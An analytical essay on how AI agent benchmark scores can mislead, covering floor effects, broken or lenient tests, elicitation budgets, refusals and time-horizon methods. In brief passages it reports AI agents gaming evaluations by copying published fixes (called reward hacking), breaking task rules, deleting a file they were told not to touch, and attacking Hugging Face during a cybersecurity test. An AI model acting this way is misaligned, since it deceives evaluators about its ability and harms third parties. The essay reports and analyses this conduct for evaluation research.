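Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions from 2025, had a particularly strict filter. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write questions that leading models of the time couldn't answer. About 13,000 attempts succeeded, and the makers kept 2,500 of those questions. Those models scored low largely because of this filter.

If a benchmark's maker removes the questions a model got right, the model's score can later rise without any improvement in the model. Suppose the maker starts with 1,000 questions, and the model has no chance on 500 of them and a 30% chance on each of the rest. It gets about 150 right, or 15%, and the maker removes those. The model's score on the remaining 850 is zero, but 350 of them are questions it had a 30% chance of getting right and happened to miss. If the same model tries the 850 questions again, it gets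 about 105 right, and its score rises from 0% to about 12%.

This is regression to the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time. A new model of the same overall ability would probably gain a little more, like next year's class in the teacher's test example.

The effect is smaller if the filter is more thorough. If the maker keeps only the questions that the model misses five times in a row, the model scores about 4% on the sixth attempt. Regression also can't explain large gains, because in this example the old model's expected score never exceeds the original 15%. Makers can check for regression just by running the old model again on the finished set. They should then compare later models with that second score, not with the zero.

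Selection can also happen during task design. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a pipeline that analyses climate data. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks repeatedly and adjusted the design until the tasks were challenging but still solvable in principle. In the final results, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed three of the 46, tying for fourth among 17 models. The tuning doesn't seem to have disadvantaged it much relative to the others, but it may have lowered all the scores if models tend to struggle with the same tasks.

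### Fifty steps in a row

Even without any selection, the pass rate on long tasks rises very unevenly as an agent improves. Suppose an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability. The chance of passing is that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of passing a task | Chance of no passes on 38 such tasks |
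|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 82% |
| 95% | 8% | 5% |
| 98% | 36% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 61% | almost 0 |

An agent with 90% reliability gets 45 of the 50 steps right on average, but most likely scores zero on the whole set. Improving its reliability to 95% raises its pass rate by only about 7 points, while going from 95% to 99% raises it by another 53.

A long period near zero can therefore come just before a rapid rise, but it doesn't have to. An agent that gets half the steps right also scores zero, and would still score practically zero after improving to 80%. The pass rate alone isn't enough to distinguish this agent from the one at 90%.

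### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers had a similar dispute about what happens when language models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not predict such an ability.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps mostly come from the choice of metric. In their analysis, the probability p of getting a single token right improves smoothly with model size. If all L tokens of the answer must be right, accuracy is about pᴸ, the formula behind the table above. If the metric is instead the number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), the improvement looks gradual.

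"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using the GPT-3 family on tasks such as adding two four-digit numbers. When only the exact answer counted, accuracy seemed to jump at a certain model size. When the same outputs were scored by their number of errors, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models got the exact answer more often than chance, at rates too low for the earlier, smaller tests to measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable choice is correct.

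Critics accept that the choice of metric matters but doubt that it fully explains emergence. For many purposes a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so the all-or-nothing metric may be the one people care about. In that case, a smoother metric removes the surprise only if people can use it to predict when the pass rate will rise. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei still stressed that emergence is hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

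There is also evidence that some jumps remain under a smoother metric. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a threshold. The threshold remained when they used continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also lists discontinuities that persist, including training runs that fall into two separate groups depending on their random starting point. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described the suddenness as contested.

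A pass rate of zero on a top tier is compatible with both explanations. If pass rates jump because of the metric, researchers can get some warning by watching a smoother measure. If the ability itself appears suddenly, that measure may also stay low until shortly before the jump.

### When steps aren't independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent. Steps in an agent's work are even less independent, because an agent can see the result of one action before choosing the next.

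Agents that can recover from errors pass long tasks more often than the table shows. Suppose an agent makes an error on 10% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five of those errors. Its effective reliability is 98% per step, so it passes a 50-step task 36% of the time instead of 0.5%.

Errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent's reliability averages 98%, with 100% on half of the tasks and 96% on the other half. It passes all of the first half and 13% of the second, for an overall pass rate of 56%. If errors were spread evenly over the tasks, the pass rate would be 36%.

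Other kinds of dependence lower the agent's chance of success. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way to see where agents fail. They collected over 3,100 runs across websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. Some of the longer tasks had extra steps that the agent couldn't skip, while others combined several short tasks into one.

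As tasks got longer, success rates held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening on website tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. In those three settings, the gap between GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, the two models compared most fully, narrowed as both success rates approached zero, another example of the floor effect.

If the agents were equally reliable at every step, their success rate would fall most at the beginning and then level off. Instead, it fell relatively little at first, which suggests that reliability falls as a task goes on. But Wang and colleagues measured length by the number of subtasks rather than the number of actions, so the shape of the curve is only a rough guide.

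Their analysis of failures gives some reasons why reliability might fall. They sorted failures into seven types, three of which occur mainly in long tasks:

- The agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context. In one example, an agent that had been told not to modify sensitive system files later deleted one.
- The agent loses information because the record of its work has grown too long to fit in its context.
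- The agent builds on an earlier mistake, for example by continuing as if a failed command had worked.

The other four are planning errors, false assumptions, misread instructions and changes in the environment that the agent misses. Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. The categories are somewhat fuzzy. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed well with a human expert on a test of 40 failed runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61). The models tested are from 2025, so the lengths at which they failed don't apply to current agents.

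An early mistake that spoils later steps affects partial credit more than the pass rate. Under strict grading, one unrepaired error fails the task whatever happens afterward, but under partial credit each later error can lose the agent more points. An agent whose only real problem is one early misunderstanding can therefore get a low partial score, even though fixing that misunderstanding would let it pass.

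### One success in fifty tries

An agent with a 1% chance of success on each task would score zero on most small benchmarks. But if it tries one task 50 times, it has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Given 50 attempts at each of 38 such tasks, it would complete about 15 at least once.

This assumes the agent has a 1% chance of passing each task. An agent that always passes one task in a hundred and always fails the rest also averages 1%, but retrying wouldn't raise its score. Telling these cases apart requires running each task more than once.

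Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Repeated attempts are very useful in mathematics because a program that checks formal proofs can pick out the one valid proof among 50. A company that receives 50 sets of accounts, 49 of them wrong, would have to check them all and might be better off doing the work itself.

The agents are poor at recognising success. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that 92% of its agents' claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes and averaged 24 claims per failed run. The harness checked every claim with the grader and sent the agent back to work if the claim was wrong. Without such a check, which is usually missing outside a benchmark, some of the runs that eventually passed would have ended early with a wrong result.

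### Progress in runs that never pass

Both versions of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench give partial credit, so they show some of the progress that a pass rate near zero leaves out. The grader scores each part of a task from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, and an average of at least 0.95 counts as a pass. In the July version, 17 models each tried 46 tasks once, for 782 runs in total. Only 50 runs passed, and 241 scored below 0.05, which is almost no progress. The other 491 were in between, including 90 near misses with scores from 0.75 to 0.95, nearly twice the number of passes.

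With a stricter pass mark of 1.0, ten of the 17 models passed no tasks, though their average scores varied. The models that passed exactly one task at the 0.95 mark had average scores between 0.27 and 0.32, which are so close that, with one run per task, their order could easily be due to chance.

The October version has 77 tasks and doubles the time limit to three hours. It also runs the grader every half hour, so Li and colleagues could track an agent's progress during a run. Of 1,145 runs by 15 models, 192 passed, or about 17%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 37 of the 77 tasks.

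The average score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. Of the 693 runs in this comparison, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first half hour, and 60 first passed after that point. Among failed runs on the original tasks, every model's average score was higher after three hours than after one. Scores sometimes fell, mostly in games and puzzles where a later move can spoil a good position, but only 65 runs ended more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint.

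A table of pass rates also hides differences between unsolved tasks. Of the 77 tasks, there are 24 that no model passed. On nine of these, no model scored above 0.2, and eight of the nine involve finding and repairing faults in a data analysis. On each of the other 15, at least one model scored above 0.2. The next generation of models seems more likely to pass these 15, although a score just above 0.2 is still far from a pass.

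Scores under the two kinds of grading differed most on 30 new tasks in which the agent has to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program. The agent sees how the program behaves in six situations, and the grader tests the agent's version on three others. The average score was 0.221 with strict grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Li and colleagues conclude that strict grading discards substantial progress.

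If every strict pass also gets full partial credit, the failed runs on these tasks averaged about 0.55. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were halfway to a solution. If the first stages are much easier than the last ones, an agent could reach 0.55 without solving any of the difficult part.

### Half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an even larger gap on 108 tasks that agents do mostly by operating ordinary desktop software and websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim, which involves reading the company's rules, finding receipts and bank charges, looking up employee details in an older claim, responding to an email that arrives while it is working, and asking the user about an inconsistency.

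The grader checks an average of 27 points per task in the computer's final state, and an agent passes only if all of them are right. The table gives results from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Some models could send several actions per turn, while others sent one at a time.

| Model | Actions per turn | Pass rate (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6 | 54.8 |
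| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9 | 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6 | 22.3 |

These figures test the simple step model. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of getting each of 27 equally weighted points right, it would pass less than one task in ten million. It passed about one in five, which would require a chance of about 94% on each point if the points were independent. Its successes must therefore be heavily concentrated in certain tasks. The step model explains how small improvements can turn into large ones, but it can't convert a partial score into a pass rate.

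GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, yet Opus passed 5 percentage points more of the tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* interprets this as Opus being better at turning partial progress into finished work. That may be right, but the difference is only about six of the 108 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, a difference of this size would be about one standard error, so it could well be chance.

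*OSWorld 2.0* also concludes that using more tokens mostly increases partial credit, not the number of completed tasks. Its figures don't really support this. Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was higher by about a tenth, but its pass rate was higher by more than half. The comparison is also between two different models, so it can't show how extra tokens would have affected either one.

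Pass rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in this comparison passed a task longer than 163 minutes. Partial scores remained high on the longest tasks, so the agents made progress even on tasks they didn't pass.

Task length explains only part of the low scores. The agents' average partial scores were below 0.3 on 44% of the tasks that a person can finish in under half an hour. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. People close it easily, but the agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot. An agent that can't act quickly enough will probably fail at this point every time. Higher reliability on the other steps would raise its partial score without bringing it any closer to a pass.

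### When does partial credit predict a pass?

Partial credit is most informative when the remaining work is similar to what the agent has already done. If an agent correctly extracts 45 of 50 figures from similar documents, a slightly better agent may well get all 50. But if an agent sets up a simulation and can't get the physics right, partial scores on that task may stay the same through several generations of models.

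The grader can also reward easy preliminaries. In the bookshop example, suppose the grader gave half the credit for a workbook that opens and has twelve rows. An agent that couldn't add up the sales would still get 0.5. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving little weight to the public checks on file formats and simple examples, and most of the weight to harder, hidden cases. OSWorld 2.0 reviewed its checkpoints for the same problem. Weights could also depend on each check's difficulty, which item response models can estimate from how often agents pass it.

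In the July version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, seven models stopped short of passing a task made up of four legal matters, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, although each had about 20 minutes left. Since they all stopped at nearly the same point, most of the task was probably within reach of all seven, and the rest probably required something they all lacked or failed to check. A score of 0.85 on this task is therefore little help in judging which model is closest to passing.

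Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks in that version but had five near misses, and Li and colleagues describe such results as a likely early sign of progress. They name four of the five tasks, all labeled "easy" in the October version, meaning that each had an average score of at least 0.5 across models. The near misses may therefore be due as much to the tasks being easier as to the model being close to passing.

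Across the 17 models in the July version, average scores and pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.74. Models with more partial credit generally passed more tasks at the time, but this doesn't show whether partial credit predicts later passes. To test that, researchers would have to check whether a model's successor was more likely to pass the tasks on which the earlier model earned high partial credit than those on which it earned little.

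Two OpenAI models in the October version allow a rough test of whether partial credit predicts passes by a later model. On the 30 tasks about reproducing a program, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.84 and passed 18. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 0.93 and passed 24. On the other 47 tasks, Sol averaged only 0.57 and passed 14, while Astra passed 13. Passes increased only on the tasks where Sol's average was already high, as one would expect if partial credit is predictive. But the two groups contain different kinds of work, and Astra may simply have improved more at one of them.

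## When does a score reflect the test rather than the model?

The calculations so far assume that agents pass the tasks they can do and fail the ones they can't. But an agent can also fail because the tests reject correct work, its budget runs out, or a safety filter stops it, and it can pass by copying the answer. These errors can be large even in well-known benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, one model's score fell by 14 points when testers blocked its access to published fixes.

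### Correct work that fails

To select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a faulty evaluation could make a model's risky abilities look smaller or larger than they are.

By February 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of limits in the models or faults in the tasks. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

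The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. One task is to make pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code, read the type hints in Python files. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description doesn't ask for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

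The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because the model o3 had trouble with them. The model consistently solved the other 362, so their tests accept at least one solution. If all 362 are sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, or 16.4%.

### A ceiling below 100%

If a share b of the tasks reject all correct work, an agent that solves a share s of the sound tasks scores (1 − b) × s. If b is 16.4%, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best score in February, 80.9%, would mean that the agent solved about 97% of the sound tasks.

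Contamination can lift a model's score above this ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that worked only from the description would probably have failed.

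By the same arithmetic, the tasks that stay unsolved longest are more likely to be broken. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are broken and no agent ever passes them.

| Sound tasks solved | Score | Tasks left unsolved | Share of those that are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 550 | 18% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 190 | 53% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 109 | 92% |

As agents improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so broken tasks make up a larger share of their failures. When an agent scores 81%, more than half of the 19% of tasks it fails are impossible.

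A few broken tasks matter much less when scores are near zero. If an agent passes 2 of 38 tasks and 8 of the others are broken, its score is 5.3% instead of 6.7%. The danger is that most of a top tier might be broken, especially if its makers chose the tasks because agents failed them. Mathematical problems with known answers can be broken too, as Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath showed.

### Tests that are too lenient

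OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, a benchmark from Scale AI that covers more varied software projects. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned against the switch. Its author audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and often found tests that barely checked the required feature. For example, one task is to let people register with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address.

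The audit also found a test that requires a wrong answer. A program's "is not one of" operator wrongly behaved like "is one of", and the tests date from before its developers fixed the mistake. To pass, the operator has to return "false" for the number 3 and a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, even though 3 is not in the list.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automated filter screened the 731 public tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgements, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and the total came to 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4% figure, it applies to the whole public set,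 though it may be too low because the closer reviews covered only flagged tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The highest honest score may be about 75–77%, rather than the 70% that Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, suggests. The 30% of tasks judged faulty includes some with lenient tests, which raise scores. This was the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the reviewing agents named it in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves 23–25% of the benchmark that might reject correct work. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That exceeds the ceiling, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least 25 or so tasks with misleading instructions or unfair tests.

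### Harnesses, budgets and refusals

Even with sound tasks, a score depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through the harness, prompts, tools and budget. The same model scored very differently under ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses. In *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, Buntz (2026) points to a smaller difference on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on version 2.0 and 92.1% on version 2.1. Buntz attributes the gain to the harness and the time limit, but the version changed too, so some of it may come from the tasks.

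Benchmark budgets are often far smaller than the cost of having a person do the same work. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports on MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the research organisation METR in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Its developers write that other software benchmarks often allow $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, while the researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. With a $10 limit, the model would probably have failed the task. A large budget doesn't guarantee success, though. One attempt at one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600, and no model rebuilt any program of that size.

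Testers also change limits as models improve. In July 2026, Scale AI raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500 in a benchmark of questions about large codebases, according to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. If older models keep their scores from the lower limit, part of the newer models' lead may come from the extra steps.

A model can also score low because it refuses the task. Notebookcheck reports that in a security test with a deliberately vulnerable app, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused immediately in nearly every run. It used a median of 9,000 tokens, while every other model used more than 100,000. Its low score therefore reflects its refusals and is very little evidence of whether it could have done the task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the task in two of ten runs and came close in several others before its safeguards ended the session.

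### GDPx

Refusals changed the ranking on GDPx, which the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis launched on 2 November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where advanced models bring high returns. They therefore object to choosing tasks by share of the economy or from O*NET, the occupational database that *Agents' Last Exam* used. They left out government, real estate and insurance and chose 11 domains:

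- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering, cybersecurity and biology
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- alignment, which concerns whether AI systems behave as people intend, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI

SemiAnalysis wanted GDPx to improve on GDPval, where the prompt supplies all the details and human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a sample. GDPx has 206 tasks, with a default limit of eight hours each. Each model gets three attempts at a task, and every domain counts equally in the final score. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the agent has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files.

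Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Each model ran in its maker's own harness where possible, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per task and Carbon about $16.

Every model scored zero in law on GDPx, including Gemini 4 Argon, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance, but these results don't show that agents can't do legal work. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, which collects results from many benchmarks, lists a score of 46.0% for Gemini 4 Argon on a different set of legal tasks. The GDPx tasks may be much harder, but law and finance also use all-or-nothing grading by default, which hides partial progress. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* also lists only one supplier of tasks for each domain, so a mistake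 in one firm's approach could affect every score in law.

Kan and colleagues say that safety classifiers, programs that block requests flagged as dangerous, lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. The classifiers sometimes intervened during cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. Without those three domains, Astra moves from third place to first.

Opus 5.5 was 2.4 points ahead of Astra on average, which adds up to about 26 points over 11 domains. If Astra came out ahead after SemiAnalysis removed three domains, and the rest of the scoring stayed the same, Opus must have led by more than 26 points in total in those three, or almost 9 points per domain on average. Astra's classifiers may have blocked more tasks, but Opus may also be better at some of this work. Removing whole domains can't separate these explanations. Counting the refusals would be more informative, as would rerunning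 the tasks with the classifiers switched off, which would require the companies' cooperation.

Newer models soon overtook the 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 26 November. They consider the rankings with and without the three domains equally defensible, since a user loses out when a model refuses, while a researcher may want to know what the model could have done. However, the November ranking without the three domains also gives partial credit in law and finance, so it can't show the effect of the classifiers alone. GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than its predecessor, but the model itself now refuses tasks that the old classifiers would have blocked.

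According to Tamindir, the 14 firms that supplied the tasks also sell training data to AI companies. A company that had bought similar exercises from one of them could have an advantage in that domain. The suppliers also have a reason to make the tasks very hard, because they benefit if models look weak in the fields they sell data for. The first possibility would raise scores and the second would lower them, but neither is evidence that the scores are wrong.

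### When an agent doesn't need the skill

Scores that are too high often come from a shortcut in the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent can't succeed without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The protocol includes everything between the task and the score, such as the files the agent can open, its tools, the feedback it gets and the grader.

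Shao and colleagues look for three things in the record of a run: a shortcut that the protocol exposed, signs that the agent used it, and credit from the grader for the result. An agent that opens a file of hidden answers but never uses it hasn't inflated its score. A score can also be inflated without the agent doing anything wrong, as when a grader gives full marks to an empty submission. GPT-5.5, a language model, judges each suspicious passage and has to cite evidence, which they then check against the saved files.

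An audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks found misleading scores in 67.0% of the 494 runs from Frontier Science, a set of research questions from OpenAI. In most of these misleading runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, had a similar rate, but only 36 of its runs were audited. These two benchmarks were exceptions. Outside Frontier Science, the audit found 100 cases in 1,891 runs, or about 5%, even though five benchmarks contributed only runs that had been preselected as suspicious.

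To measure how much a shortcut raises a score, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without it from the score with it. Across five comparisons on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest came from a benchmark whose grader gave an empty submission full marks. The same submission got zero when they rescored it with a check for valid files. In another comparison, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which others, but the program that made the data always listed causes before effects. A method that exploited this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the shortcut.

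The Frontier Science figure of 0.447 is less convincing. It is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the other runs (0.403). If papers are easier to find for easier questions, some of that gap would remain even if the agents couldn't find any papers.

Cursor, which makes the coding harness of the same name, ran a more direct test on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. According to Hyrax, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successes with a retrieved fix had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the drop was only 14 points. The model could apparently pass about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, although it may have remembered some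 fixes from training. Counting how often agents use a shortcut can therefore greatly overstate how much the shortcut raises the score.

### Copied fixes and reward hacking

Senior SWE-bench, which tests agents on software work at a senior engineer's level, has the same problem. Its tasks involve public software packages, and newer releases may already contain the fix. Snorkel AI reports "consistent reward hacking", including agents copying fixes from newer releases, and says that five tasks were removed from the score. In October 2026, the top scores on the remaining tasks were 39.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 36.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 34.7% for Claude Fable 5.1.

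Dropping the tasks keeps known copying out of the comparison, but it doesn't remove copying that nobody noticed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. It stopped using SWE-bench Pro altogether, before OpenAI's audit.

An engineer who found that a newer release had already solved a problem might sensibly copy the fix. When an agent does the same, its score is misleading only if people take it as a measure of how well the agent can write the fix itself. An agent can also break a rule without gaining any points. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts, according to Tamindir, but we can't tell from that figure how many scores were too high. The consequences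 can also extend beyond a benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Checking a hard task

When nearly every agent fails a task, its makers can run a reference solution through the grader to check that a pass is possible. This doesn't show that the grader accepts other correct solutions. Every task in SWE-bench, including the 82 with serious faults, has a human fix that passes its tests. A second solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, is a better test of whether the grader is too strict. Makers can also submit an empty or deliberately incomplete solution to check whether the grader is too lenient.

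An even better check is to have people complete the task with only the instructions and tools the agent gets. In the pyreverse task, a skilled programmer would fail too, unless they happened to pick the same function name. Reading a task is a much weaker check than doing it. Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* describes three stages of human checking, including one for the relevance of the tests, but both benchmarks still had many broken tasks. However, having people complete the hardest professional tasks is expensive, because one attempt can take weeks.

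Transcripts can show whether an agent refused, ran out of time, copied an answer or did correct work that the grader rejected. Language models make it practical to review thousands of transcripts, though they make some mistakes. Shao and colleagues' method caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones on 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled. A transcript may not show that a model remembered an answer, so testers can also question the model directly. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task over 15 turns, which produced the word-for-word fixes described earlier.

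Testers can also run the same model in several harnesses and with larger budgets. If it then passes, the earlier failure was at least partly due to the setup. If it still fails, the task is more likely to be beyond the model, though it might pass with a better harness.

Benchmark makers can use a private set, such as the one SWE-bench Pro takes from startups' own code, to detect leaked answers. If a model does much better on public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen some of the public answers. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faults. The audits by OpenAI and on LessWrong examined public tasks, and the private ones could have just as many bad tests. Makers could let a few outside auditors see the private tasks, or publish each set after they stop using it.

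## How is progress tracked when scores bunch at zero or at the top?

Even when every task is sound and no agent cheats, a benchmark stops measuring progress if nearly all agents fail it or nearly all pass. Researchers address this by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them, or grading results more finely than pass or fail. These methods have kept trend lines going through 2026, although the best-known one ran out of long tasks in May.

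### How much one task can tell

Item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, treats each attempt at a task as a matter of chance that depends on ability. In its simplest form, an agent with ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. An agent with two more units of ability passes 88% of the time, and one with four more passes 98%.

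A small gain in ability raises P, the agent's chance of passing a task, at the rate P(1 − P). The outcome of one attempt, scored 1 or 0, also has a variance of P(1 − P). The information an attempt gives about ability is the squared rate divided by the variance, which is again P(1 − P). This is 0.25 for a task the agent passes half the time and 0.0099, about 1/25 as much, for one it passes 1% or 99% of the time.

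If an agent has a 1% chance of solving each of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, the whole tier gives about as much information about its ability as one or two tasks it has an even chance of solving. A top tier therefore becomes useful for measuring the best agents at about the time they solve enough of its tasks that it no longer looks unsolved.

Benchmark makers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but that breaks the trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Dong and colleagues found that only a third of the agent results in a flagship model card can be compared like for like with those of the same company's previous flagship.

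### From pass rates to task length

METR used human working time as a common scale. Its first study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from ones that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to ones that take up to a working day. This range let METR place GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes complex programs.

For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Each AI agent gets six runs at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve like the one above, with task length in the role of difficulty. One way to write it is

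P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(H/t))).

Here t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of that time. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and P is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon.

An agent with a 4-hour horizon and a k of 1 passes a 16-hour task, which is two doublings longer, with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which its odds of success are 4 to 1. At that length, log₂(H/t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so t is 4 / 2^1.39, or about 1.5 hours. If k were only 0.5, the agent would pass 27% of 16-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would fall to 35 minutes. Two agents with the same 4-hour horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

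The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works, which is typically several times less. Length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent, so a 50% horizon does not mean the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed around a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

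### Where the long tasks ran out

METR needs both tasks an agent passes and tasks it fails to locate the 50% point. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January.

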